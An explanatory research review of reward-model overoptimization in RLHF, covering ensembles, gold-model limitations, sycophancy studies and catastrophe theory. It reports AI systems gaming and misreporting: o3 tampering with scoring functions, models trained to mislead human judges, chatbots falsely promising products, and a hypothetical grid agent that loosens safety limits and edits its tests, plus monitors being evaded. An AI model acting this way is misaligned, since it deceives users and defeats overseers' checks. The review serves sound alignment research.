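The value of another model depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the models already in the ensemble. If k models have errors of equal variance and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the mean of their scores is as accurate as the mean of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

models with independent errors. Afrin and Shihab call this the effective size of the ensemble.

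| Average correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2. This is consistent with the small benefit Coste's team found from adding a fifth model, though they didn't measure correlations.

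The effective size also determines how much harder a developer can safely optimize. Afrin and Shihab prove that if these errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, they inflate the score of the response that best-of-n picks by at most √(2v ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the combined score. An ensemble divides v by its effective size, so ln n can grow by the same factor without raising this limit. If a developer trusts one reward model up to n = 100, five models with a correlation of 0.5 reach the same limit at about n = 2,200. An unlimited number of such models would reach it at n = 10,000, and five independent models at n = 10 billion.

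Real ensembles seem to be closer to the correlated case. In one audit, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models had an effective size of about 1.5, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56. They measured errors against another learned judge, and they show that noise in the judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole ensemble, so the true effective size may be somewhat higher.

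In a second audit, five reward models scored 32 attempts at each of 120 math problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and no more elaborate way of combining the scores did significantly better. A perfect judge would have chosen a correct answer for about 37%. Ensembling all five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model. The attempts came from a very small language model that rarely solved a problem, so these differences come from only a few answers.

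### A theory of averaging

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (May 2026), offers a proof that averaging reward models reduces overoptimization. It compares the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the one that is optimal for the mean score of k reward models, both under the same KL penalty. According to the theorem, the expected gap in true reward between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

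The proof first bounds the gap for any proxy:

gap ≤ C × (standard deviation of true reward) × (typical error of the proxy)

Both the standard deviation and the typical error are computed over responses from the initial policy. Averaging k independent, unbiased models divides the typical error by √k, so quadrupling the ensemble's size halves the bound.

C depends heavily on the penalty's coefficient, λ. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the proof gives C = e^(2/λ)/λ. That is 7.4 when λ is 1 but about 4.9 billion when λ is 0.1, even though the gap can never exceed 2. The proof also gives an alternative value, based on how improbable a response is under the initial policy, but this too is enormous for long answers. The theorem therefore gives developers little practical assurance under strong optimization, where they need it most.

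The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem. It requires the models' errors to be independent and each model's expected score for every response to equal the true reward. The paper suggests different training runs as an example of such models. If we treat the data as fixed, runs on the same comparisons with different seeds are independent, but their average reflects the data, including any labeler bias. If we treat the data as random too, the biases might cancel across many possible datasets, but the runs are no longer independent because they share a dataset. Either way, adding more runs doesn't remove an error that comes from the data.

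Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, and their experiments don't test ensembles. The theorem explains why an ensemble corrects random errors specific to individual training runs, which were the main source of error in Coste's experiment with random label noise. It doesn't cover systematic biases, such as those behind the lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

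### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble must score every response several times. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters took about four times as long as one, both to train and to run. Pretraining a separate language model for each member, the most effective design in Eisenstein's experiments, takes far more compute.

The members of an ensemble can share most of their network. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave a single 1.3-billion-parameter model three output layers, each producing its own score, and used the lowest score as the reward. In PPO, this achieved about the same gold reward as three complete reward models, with less memory and training time. They stopped at three because they understood earlier work to show no benefit from more, although Coste and colleagues had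 found a noticeable gain from a fourth. All three scores are computed from the same internal representation of an answer, so anything missing from that representation will affect all of them. The test is unlikely to reveal such errors because its gold model came from the same family as the proxies.

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid the extra compute of running an ensemble. According to *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the method fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting model with different training settings, then averages their parameters into one model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the averaging as a way to smooth out individual models' errors and reports that WARM reduced reward hacking in held-out tests.

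Averaging the parameters of linear models gives exactly the mean of their scores, but for neural networks it only approximates that mean. The approximation is more likely to work if the networks haven't moved far from a common starting point, so models with different pretraining can't be combined this way. WARM also produces only one score, so a developer can't take the minimum of several scores or penalize disagreement between models.

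Fu and Xue merge parts of one model instead. They start from a language model already fine-tuned on example answers and copy some of its layers to make eight "experts", one that is always active and seven that are each active only for some text. They train the enlarged model on comparisons to turn it into a reward model, then combine the experts into a single set of layers, with a weight of 75% on the one that was always active. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but the merged model runs at the same speed.

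In their PPO experiments, the best versions generally reached higher gold rewards than WARM or ensembles of four. Gold reward still fell after its peak, though much less than with an ordinary reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the final answers, the best merged model beat the mean of a four-model ensemble on 22% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest. That makes it a reasonable substitute for an ensemble, since it takes a quarter of the compute to run. The comparison with an ordinary reward model is less informative because that model was very weak. On a two-choice helpfulness test, it picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing.

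## What does a gold reward model leave out?

Most tests of KL budgets, larger reward models and ensembles count a method as a success if it raises a gold model's score. But a reward model can go wrong in two ways. It can mispredict how the labelers would judge an answer, and the labelers' judgments can differ from what people really want. For any answer, the errors add up:

proxy score − true value = (proxy score − labelers' score) + (labelers' score − true value)

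The 2022 experiment measures the first bracket. The second is zero by design, because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the true value. The survey by Wang and colleagues uses the term "proxy gap" for the total error. Separating the two parts is useful because more comparisons and larger reward models reduce only the first.

The best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2 shows how much the second gap could matter. Gold reward reaches its peak of 1.25 at 6.25 nats. Suppose the gold model overestimates true value by 0.1d², perhaps because it scores confident-sounding answers too highly. True value is then d − 0.3d², which reaches its peak of 0.83 at 2.8 nats. A developer who stops at the gold peak gets a true value of 0.63 but believes it is 1.25.

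If the proxy matches the gold model perfectly, β is zero, gold reward never falls, and the experiment shows no overoptimization. But true value is d − 0.1d², which peaks at 25 nats and returns to its starting level at 100.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the second gap. They mention mundane problems, such as labelers choosing an answer that only appears to match what they want, and give the example of a robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also mention philosophical problems, such as how to infer the preferences of people who don't choose rationally.

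They also warn that the synthetic results might not hold for real labels, for instance because reward models may be strongly correlated with each other. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so the proxies may have learned the gold model's preferences more easily than they would have learned a person's. If so, even the first gap would be wider with human labels than the curves suggest.

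Finally, Gao et al. left out adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. They warned that the scaling laws "may break down" once models are capable enough to do so.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges to try to measure the second gap on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

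The team trained the models with PPO and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The judges had ten minutes for each program and three minutes for each answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read the whole passage. They earned more for correct verdicts.

For the passages, the team used two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general votes on the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena. All three experiments raised approval, while correctness barely changed:

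| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

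The programming task shows most clearly why a gold model might miss this. The team had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They noticed that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The judges' verdicts matched this proxy reward more closely than they matched actual correctness. The proxy's correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another, while the correlation for correctness was only 0.49.

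A gold model trained on these verdicts would probably have counted the rise in approval as an improvement, but the known answers showed that it wasn't one. When the team rewarded correctness directly, correctness did improve, and the remaining wrong answers misled the judges far less often.

The result is disputed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports major bugs in the code. The reviewers think these bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. A version of the review on LessWrong adds that the AI model Fable 5 found truncated inputs and some possible errors in the PPO code, which the writer had not checked.

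People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, but the bugs make it doubtful that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem elsewhere. The reviewers accept the general point that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed review. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' clicks, that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

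Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations generally looked good. It released the model because users in trials reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

A gold model trained on users' reactions would have missed the sycophancy, because users reacted favorably to it. A gold model based on the primary reward signal might have caught it, if OpenAI is right that this signal discouraged sycophancy. The expert testers came closest to catching it. A test designed to detect sycophancy would have been more reliable than the primary reward signal or the testers, and OpenAI said it would add such tests to its launch process.

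Users may sincerely like a flattering answer, so asking more users, or asking them more carefully, won't necessarily help. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, even though it can worsen their judgment.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations more helpful than other chatbot users did. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against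 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

In a separate study by the same team, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the team preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others. The chatbots differed in their instructions, not their training, so these studies don't show what RLHF does. They do suggest that a gold model trained on ratings after each conversation would score the sycophantic chatbot higher and would not account for the possible harm, which appeared only when the researchers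 asked about life outside the chat.

### Asking again after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences of an answer more directly, by training chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without a required feature got −1. Otherwise, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. Someone who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable product cost $600 would get 0.75.

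The team trained a chatbot on ratings that simulated shoppers gave before learning how their purchases turned out. Satisfaction rose steadily, while true utility fell and eventually became negative. In one example, the customer required 8K resolution and no television on offer had it, but the chatbot said two did. A shopper who believes this is likely to be pleased with the advice and then buy the wrong television.

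The team then tested two chatbots on 200 people. One had learned from immediate ratings, and the other from ratings that the simulated shoppers gave after learning about the outcome:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
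| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost identical, so a gold model trained on them would have scored the chatbots about the same. The difference shows up in the second rating. People's immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on later ratings but not for the other one, much as Goodhart's law would predict.

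True utility in the simulated shop also departed from the 2022 pattern, falling steadily instead of rising first. A KL budget could therefore have limited the damage but not produced a gain. The steady fall may have occurred because the easiest way to please these shoppers was to give them false hopes. The shop is artificial, and the training ratings came from a language model playing the shopper, so the size of the effect may differ in a real store.

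*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. On a benchmark of political questions, weasel words also increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

### Labels without settled preferences

These cases assume that people have definite preferences, even if their first reaction is a poor guide to them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels reflect no such preference. Behavioral scientists have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, make up preferences on the spot, and read the same question differently. These problems are common in judgments about values, which matter greatly for alignment.

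In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions, so it doesn't simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

A gold model hides this problem because it always gives the same answer the same score. If it learned from all the annotators, it would reproduce their average judgment, and a proxy could match that judgment perfectly. Researchers have to check the annotators' consistency to find the problem. Removing inconsistent annotators doesn't guarantee that the rest are right, and it may exclude people who have good reasons to be undecided.

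### Measuring both gaps in one experiment

The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues measured both gaps. Their panel of AI judges found errors in how the training judge applied the rubric, which roughly corresponds to the first gap. The second gap appeared even with a strong training judge. When the panel compared medical answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers.

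Detailed ratings made without the rubric show what it missed. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

Reducing the first gap still helped. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak training judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. This suggests that many of the weak judge's errors lowered quality, and that a better reward model is worth having even if the labels remain flawed.

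The team also compared the panel with human experts in medicine and science. Each model agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar benchmarks. However, this check covered individual rubric criteria, while the finding that answers became worse overall comes only from AI judges, which may share a bias against long answers. A better test would have experts compare whole answers without knowing which model wrote them.

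### Agents that exploit the scoring

AI agents that write and run code can sometimes get a high score by interfering with the scoring. METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, reported such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

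The model often seemed able to recognize that it was cheating. After it produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no each time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. On the task where METR tried telling it not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference.

This resembles the adversarial Goodhart that Gao and colleagues left out in 2022. METR's tests can't show whether the scaling laws break down here, because METR observed finished models and didn't track true reward as a policy moved away from its starting point.

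A proxy-gold curve could reveal this kind of cheating only if the gold score came from something the agent couldn't tamper with. A gold model that scored only the agent's final report could easily give a cheating run a high score. METR instead flagged runs in two ways, by looking for suspiciously high scores and by using another AI model, and then read the flagged runs by hand. Each method missed cases that the other found.

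Later agents behave similarly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used two AI judges to identify reward hacking. Both judges labeled 681 runs as reward hacking. In one type of task, all 41 cases they agreed on depended on evidence from the course of the run, not on anything directly visible in the code. A gold model that scored only the finished code would probably have missed them.

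In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao used small simulated worlds whose true objective they knew. In one of them, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the reward it could observe and 13.4 on the hidden reward that measured what the designers wanted. Training smaller open models on the observed reward widened the gap. Because the researchers could measure the hidden reward throughout, the setup is close to a proxy-gold experiment with the true objective as gold.

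The prompts didn't state the objective, so the agents may have partly misunderstood the task. Stating it in another of these worlds raised one model's average hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. A high hidden reward can also be misleading. One model did very well on a test of whether it would let itself be interrupted, because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. The researchers discovered this only by reading its reasoning.

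### Choosing a better gold standard

The 2022 design is still reasonable, because using a synthetic judge isolates the first gap. If gold reward falls in such an experiment, better labels alone can't fix the problem.

Researchers can also measure the second gap if the gold score comes from a better source than the labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used correct answers that people had established without a time limit, and Liang and colleagues used the outcome of a purchase. Once a simulated shop has a rule for utility, researchers can easily score every checkpoint and draw a whole curve, as they can with a gold model.

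This is harder for tasks where developers most need human judgment. Advice about a marriage has no answer key, and its effects may take years to appear. Expert time is also expensive. Wen's team needed 150 hours of human evaluation to compare models before and after training, which gives only two points on each curve. A developer could draw the full curve with a gold model and pay experts to check a few points on it, especially near the apparent peak. If the experts' ratings had already begun to fall there, the KL budget would be too large.

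A model can also learn to exploit a better gold standard. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, and cites early experimental evidence of this. Liang and colleagues partly address the problem for delayed outcomes by simulating what happens after a purchase without showing the simulator the chatbot's advice. This prevents the chatbot from improving its rating by making false promises about the product. The simulator may still be wrong about the product, and a developer would need real outcomes to find out.

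## Did measuring overoptimization narrow the problem too much?

Gao and colleagues stated their paper's main limitation more bluntly in their LessWrong summary than in the paper itself. They wrote that the mismatch between labels and human intent plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. If so, the curves describe the easier part of that problem.

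A critic can build on this to argue that the curves shifted attention from what AI systems should optimize to how far they should optimize it. On this view, the original worry was about very powerful optimizers and goals that nobody can write down, but the curves describe average scores on chat answers. Later researchers adopted this measurable version of the problem and treated the gold model as the target. The smooth curves also made it tempting to extrapolate to systems that may fail in quite different ways. The criticism fits some of the follow-up papers well, but the field as a whole much less well.

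### How different was the older worry?

An average can hide the failures that people worried about most. Suppose optimization improves most answers but makes one in 100,000 disastrous, lowering its score by 1,000 standard deviations. Those disasters lower the average by only 0.01 standard deviations, which a small gain elsewhere would offset. An average also shows little about how the answers change. When a LessWrong reader asked about qualitative trends under heavy optimization, Gao and colleagues replied that they had one example in an appendix but hadn't done much qualitative analysis.

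The question of how far to optimize is older than the curves. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant described overoptimization as using a helpful metric so much that further optimization is useless or harmful. Gao and colleagues thought theories of Goodhart's law could be critical for avoiding dangerous misalignment in future systems, and they hoped their measurements would help people develop such theories.

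In the LessWrong discussion, Gao and colleagues listed three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model may be unreliable on answers unlike its training data, it may fit that data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect people's intent. The 2022 experiment covers only the first two. One reader suggested that regularization, which favors simpler proxies, might be a general solution. The researchers replied that it fails when the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one. For example, a model might learn to report what human evaluators would believe instead of what is true. If the evaluators can't tell the difference, both rules fit their labels, and the bad one may be simpler.

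In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the problems more formally into tractable ones, which better RLHF could deal with, and fundamental ones, whose full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They count deciding how long to train before collecting fresh labels as tractable, and suggest monitoring KL divergence or the disagreement within an ensemble. They class the hacking of imperfect proxies as fundamental, citing the 2022 paper as evidence. They also consider it a fundamental problem that one person's values, let alone a whole society's, are difficult to express as a single reward function.

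One of their examples shows how an objective can be wrong before any optimization begins. Evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 the 40% of the time they notice its merits, and at 0 otherwise. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them with the Bradley-Terry formula scores A about 0.4 points higher. Yet B is worth 4 on average, even counting the times evaluators miss its merits. A gold model trained on these comparisons would also score A higher, and no KL budget would fix this.

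### What later papers treated as the truth

The best evidence that measuring overoptimization narrowed the problem too much is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Its model of alignment assumes that a gold reward encodes human preferences, and it describes labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a "real-world annotation setup", so its framing doesn't distinguish the gold model from the people it stands for. The paper calls keeping the policy within a fixed KL budget a "consensus recipe" and asks how large the budget should be.

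Most other tests of remedies also relied on a gold model or another automatic judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes the problem as a decline in "true model quality", but its experiments measured quality by GPT-4's preferences between summaries. An improvement on such a measure shows only that the policy scored better with that judge.

Researchers continued to examine the caveats, though. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their judge against a second one, Afrin and Shihab turned the caveat about shared errors into a theorem, and the teams led by Wen and Liang measured the gap between approval and real benefit.

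Theoretical work on the wider problem also continued. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) treats overoptimization as part of a broader mismatch between the objectives used at different stages of RLHF. It traces ChatGPT's hedging and verbosity to a reward model that overvalued phrases of no benefit to users. AXRP's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024) describes a theory of policies that mislead their evaluators. The theory compares the trained policy with an ideal one, the policy that best satisfies people's actual preferences. One of its two conditions for "deceptive inflation" is that the trained policy makes people overestimate what is happening by more than the ideal policy would.

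The narrowing happened mostly in research on remedies. Researchers who propose a remedy need a score to improve, and a gold model is an easy way to get one. They have less reason to ask whether the score is right than researchers who study failures.

### From chat answers to catastrophes

Gao and colleagues advised caution about extrapolating their results, and Pan and colleagues had already found abrupt drops in other settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why good test results don't make extrapolation safe. Suppose a proxy's error is at most ε for every policy the optimizer could choose. Then the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best policy, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. If the error is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss can't exceed 0.1. But tests show only that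 the error is small on the examples tested, and optimization may lead to policies for which it is much larger. A smooth curve has the same weakness, because it covers only the policies that training has already reached.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when optimizing a fixed objective ends in catastrophe. They consider what they call consequentialist objectives, which depend only on outcomes. In their model, a designer supplies a proxy reward in advance, and an agent that knows exactly how its actions affect the world picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

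Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. They set the threshold between the performance of a robot controlled by a random, untrained network and that of a superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward function. The first robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second might rearrange the whole world for an arbitrary goal, which is likely to be far worse.

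Their main theorem says how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. If some outcomes are easier to reach, p refers to the easiest. D is the information needed to raise a single choice from the level of a random goal to the safety threshold.

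The division by p is surprising, but a simple case explains it. Suppose every outcome belongs to one of a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be possible. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in nearly every group.

Now suppose that 1% of outcomes are good, and that the threshold requires choosing a good one half the time. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.3 bits

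With a million groups, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A labeler's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 36 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released. With a billion groups, it would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But those terabytes describe one particular outcome. By their own analysis, D depends on how rare good outcomes are, so it could be far smaller if many different outcomes would be fine. A reward model also has information besides the labels, because it usually starts from a language model trained on vast amounts of human writing, which contains plenty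 of evidence about what people value.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The paper argues that this barely helps, because if the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them. That seems too pessimistic for some goals, such as keeping the lights on. An enormous number of detailed outcomes satisfy that goal, and a competent grid operator can nearly always reach one of them. If p were 0.5 for such a group, the requirement in the example would drop to under 5 bits.

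People want more from a power grid than avoiding outages today. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains a grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy reward stays high until a catastrophic blackout. A designer could patch this loophole, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

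*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a closely related model with independent rewards, but nothing catastrophic happens in it because the initial policy is on average no better than a random response. A misguided choice therefore does no harm on average. In the catastrophe model, the present world is much better than most worlds a powerful optimizer might create, so a misguided choice can do great harm. The catastrophe model seems closer to the truth even for chat answers once a policy has moved far enough from its starting point, since most possible strings of text are gibberish.

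The theorem therefore gives a good reason not to infer safety from a gentle curve, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an argument for catastrophe must identify a mechanism, explain how deployment lets it have serious effects, and show why safeguards would fail to contain them. Marklund and colleagues provide a mechanism and a plausible deployment, but their model has no safeguards, such as an engineer who reviews the agent's changes to the simulator. They also leave open what happens when developers train a system for a limited time and then deploy it without further learning. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimize an objective after deployment, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

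### How far, or toward what?

The same paper gives a reason to study how far to optimize as well as what to optimize for. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy optimized to some limited strength beats the harmless baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem limits optimization with a KL penalty, and they name early stopping as another practical way to limit it. The result guarantees that a useful amount of optimization exists for a well-chosen proxy, but gives no way to find it. The 2022 curves were an attempt to find that amount by experiment.

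Restraint also limits how much good a system can do, so the paper's other proposal is not to fix the objective in advance. The designer would give feedback as the agent works, and the agent would ask about outcomes it was unsure of. This resembles the repeated rounds of fresh labels that Gao and colleagues analyzed, although they assumed the labels were correct.

People who use the curves may also keep the choice of objective in mind. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes both complaints in a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2024). He calls the RLHF objective a proxy for "what looks good to humans" and says developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to game it. He also asks how anyone could define an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke.

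In a lecture on overoptimization, Lambert names actual user satisfaction as the true goal. User satisfaction is broader than a gold model's score, but after the GPT-4o update that flattered users, it looks like another proxy. The preceding lecture in the course, the RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, covers the choice of objective and presents preferences as what developers fall back on when a task has no right answer.

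Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends this kind of research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before implementing basic solutions, and that most fields advance by solving real problems one at a time. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a reward learned from expensive human judgments. He considers the objection that RLHF covers up problems by training away whatever looks bad. He replies that researchers can still train models without it, or with a deliberately weak overseer, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of misled overseers.

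But in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and asks researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses. His own priorities include failures too rare to show up in the training data and questions whose answers human overseers can't easily judge, neither of which is measured by a curve of average gold reward.

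The 2022 measurements do reasonably well by this standard because they let people make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The best-of-n formula held up when it was used to make a real prediction. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would beat one with 100 million. Gao and colleagues guessed that the ensemble would do much worse if its members differed only in how they split or shuffled the data, because ensembling didn't seem to work very well. Coste and colleagues later found that similar ensembles helped considerably, though they mostly compared them with single models the size of one member. The 2022 results also led theorists to look beyond simple noise, and cast doubt on the KL penalty as a safeguard.

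Gao and colleagues hoped that their paper would lead to more work "bridging conceptual and empirical alignment research". They described RLHF as a first step toward recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. They saw this as one way to reduce the gap between labels and what people intend. This idea got less attention in the papers that tested ensembles and KL budgets.

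### Failures with a score and failures without one

Solving measurable problems one at a time has since become much easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, each measured by three to five benchmarks. Agents proposed methods and used each one to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. The score depended on how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method closed on each benchmark. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, where an ordinary average would give 27%.

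The top method for each of the ten failures improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on those the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that this isn't a direct comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

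The design resembles a proxy-gold experiment, with the benchmarks as the proxy and separate multi-turn audits as a check. Audit results improved as benchmark scores rose, so overoptimization wasn't apparent. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimize, the improvement didn't generalize. When the team required the agents to propose more novel methods, the resulting method for sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in the audits.

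This is good evidence for the defence, since it suggests that a failure can become quite easy to reduce once researchers have several good tests for it. It also supports the critics, because the agents have nothing to optimize without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks existed, and they contrast them with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. They caution that their results may not carry over to research that people find hard to supervise.

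Some failures lack a benchmark because they are new or rare. If a model does something terrible once in 10,000 answers, a test with 500 prompts has only about a 5% chance of catching it. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

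Fixing measured failures can also make unmeasured ones worse. When the team tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them, because fixing one failure can worsen another. This check would have missed a method that worsened an eleventh failure nobody had described.

Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI systems will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for promising methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those prices, researchers' time is probably better spent working out what the existing scores miss than finding another way to raise them.
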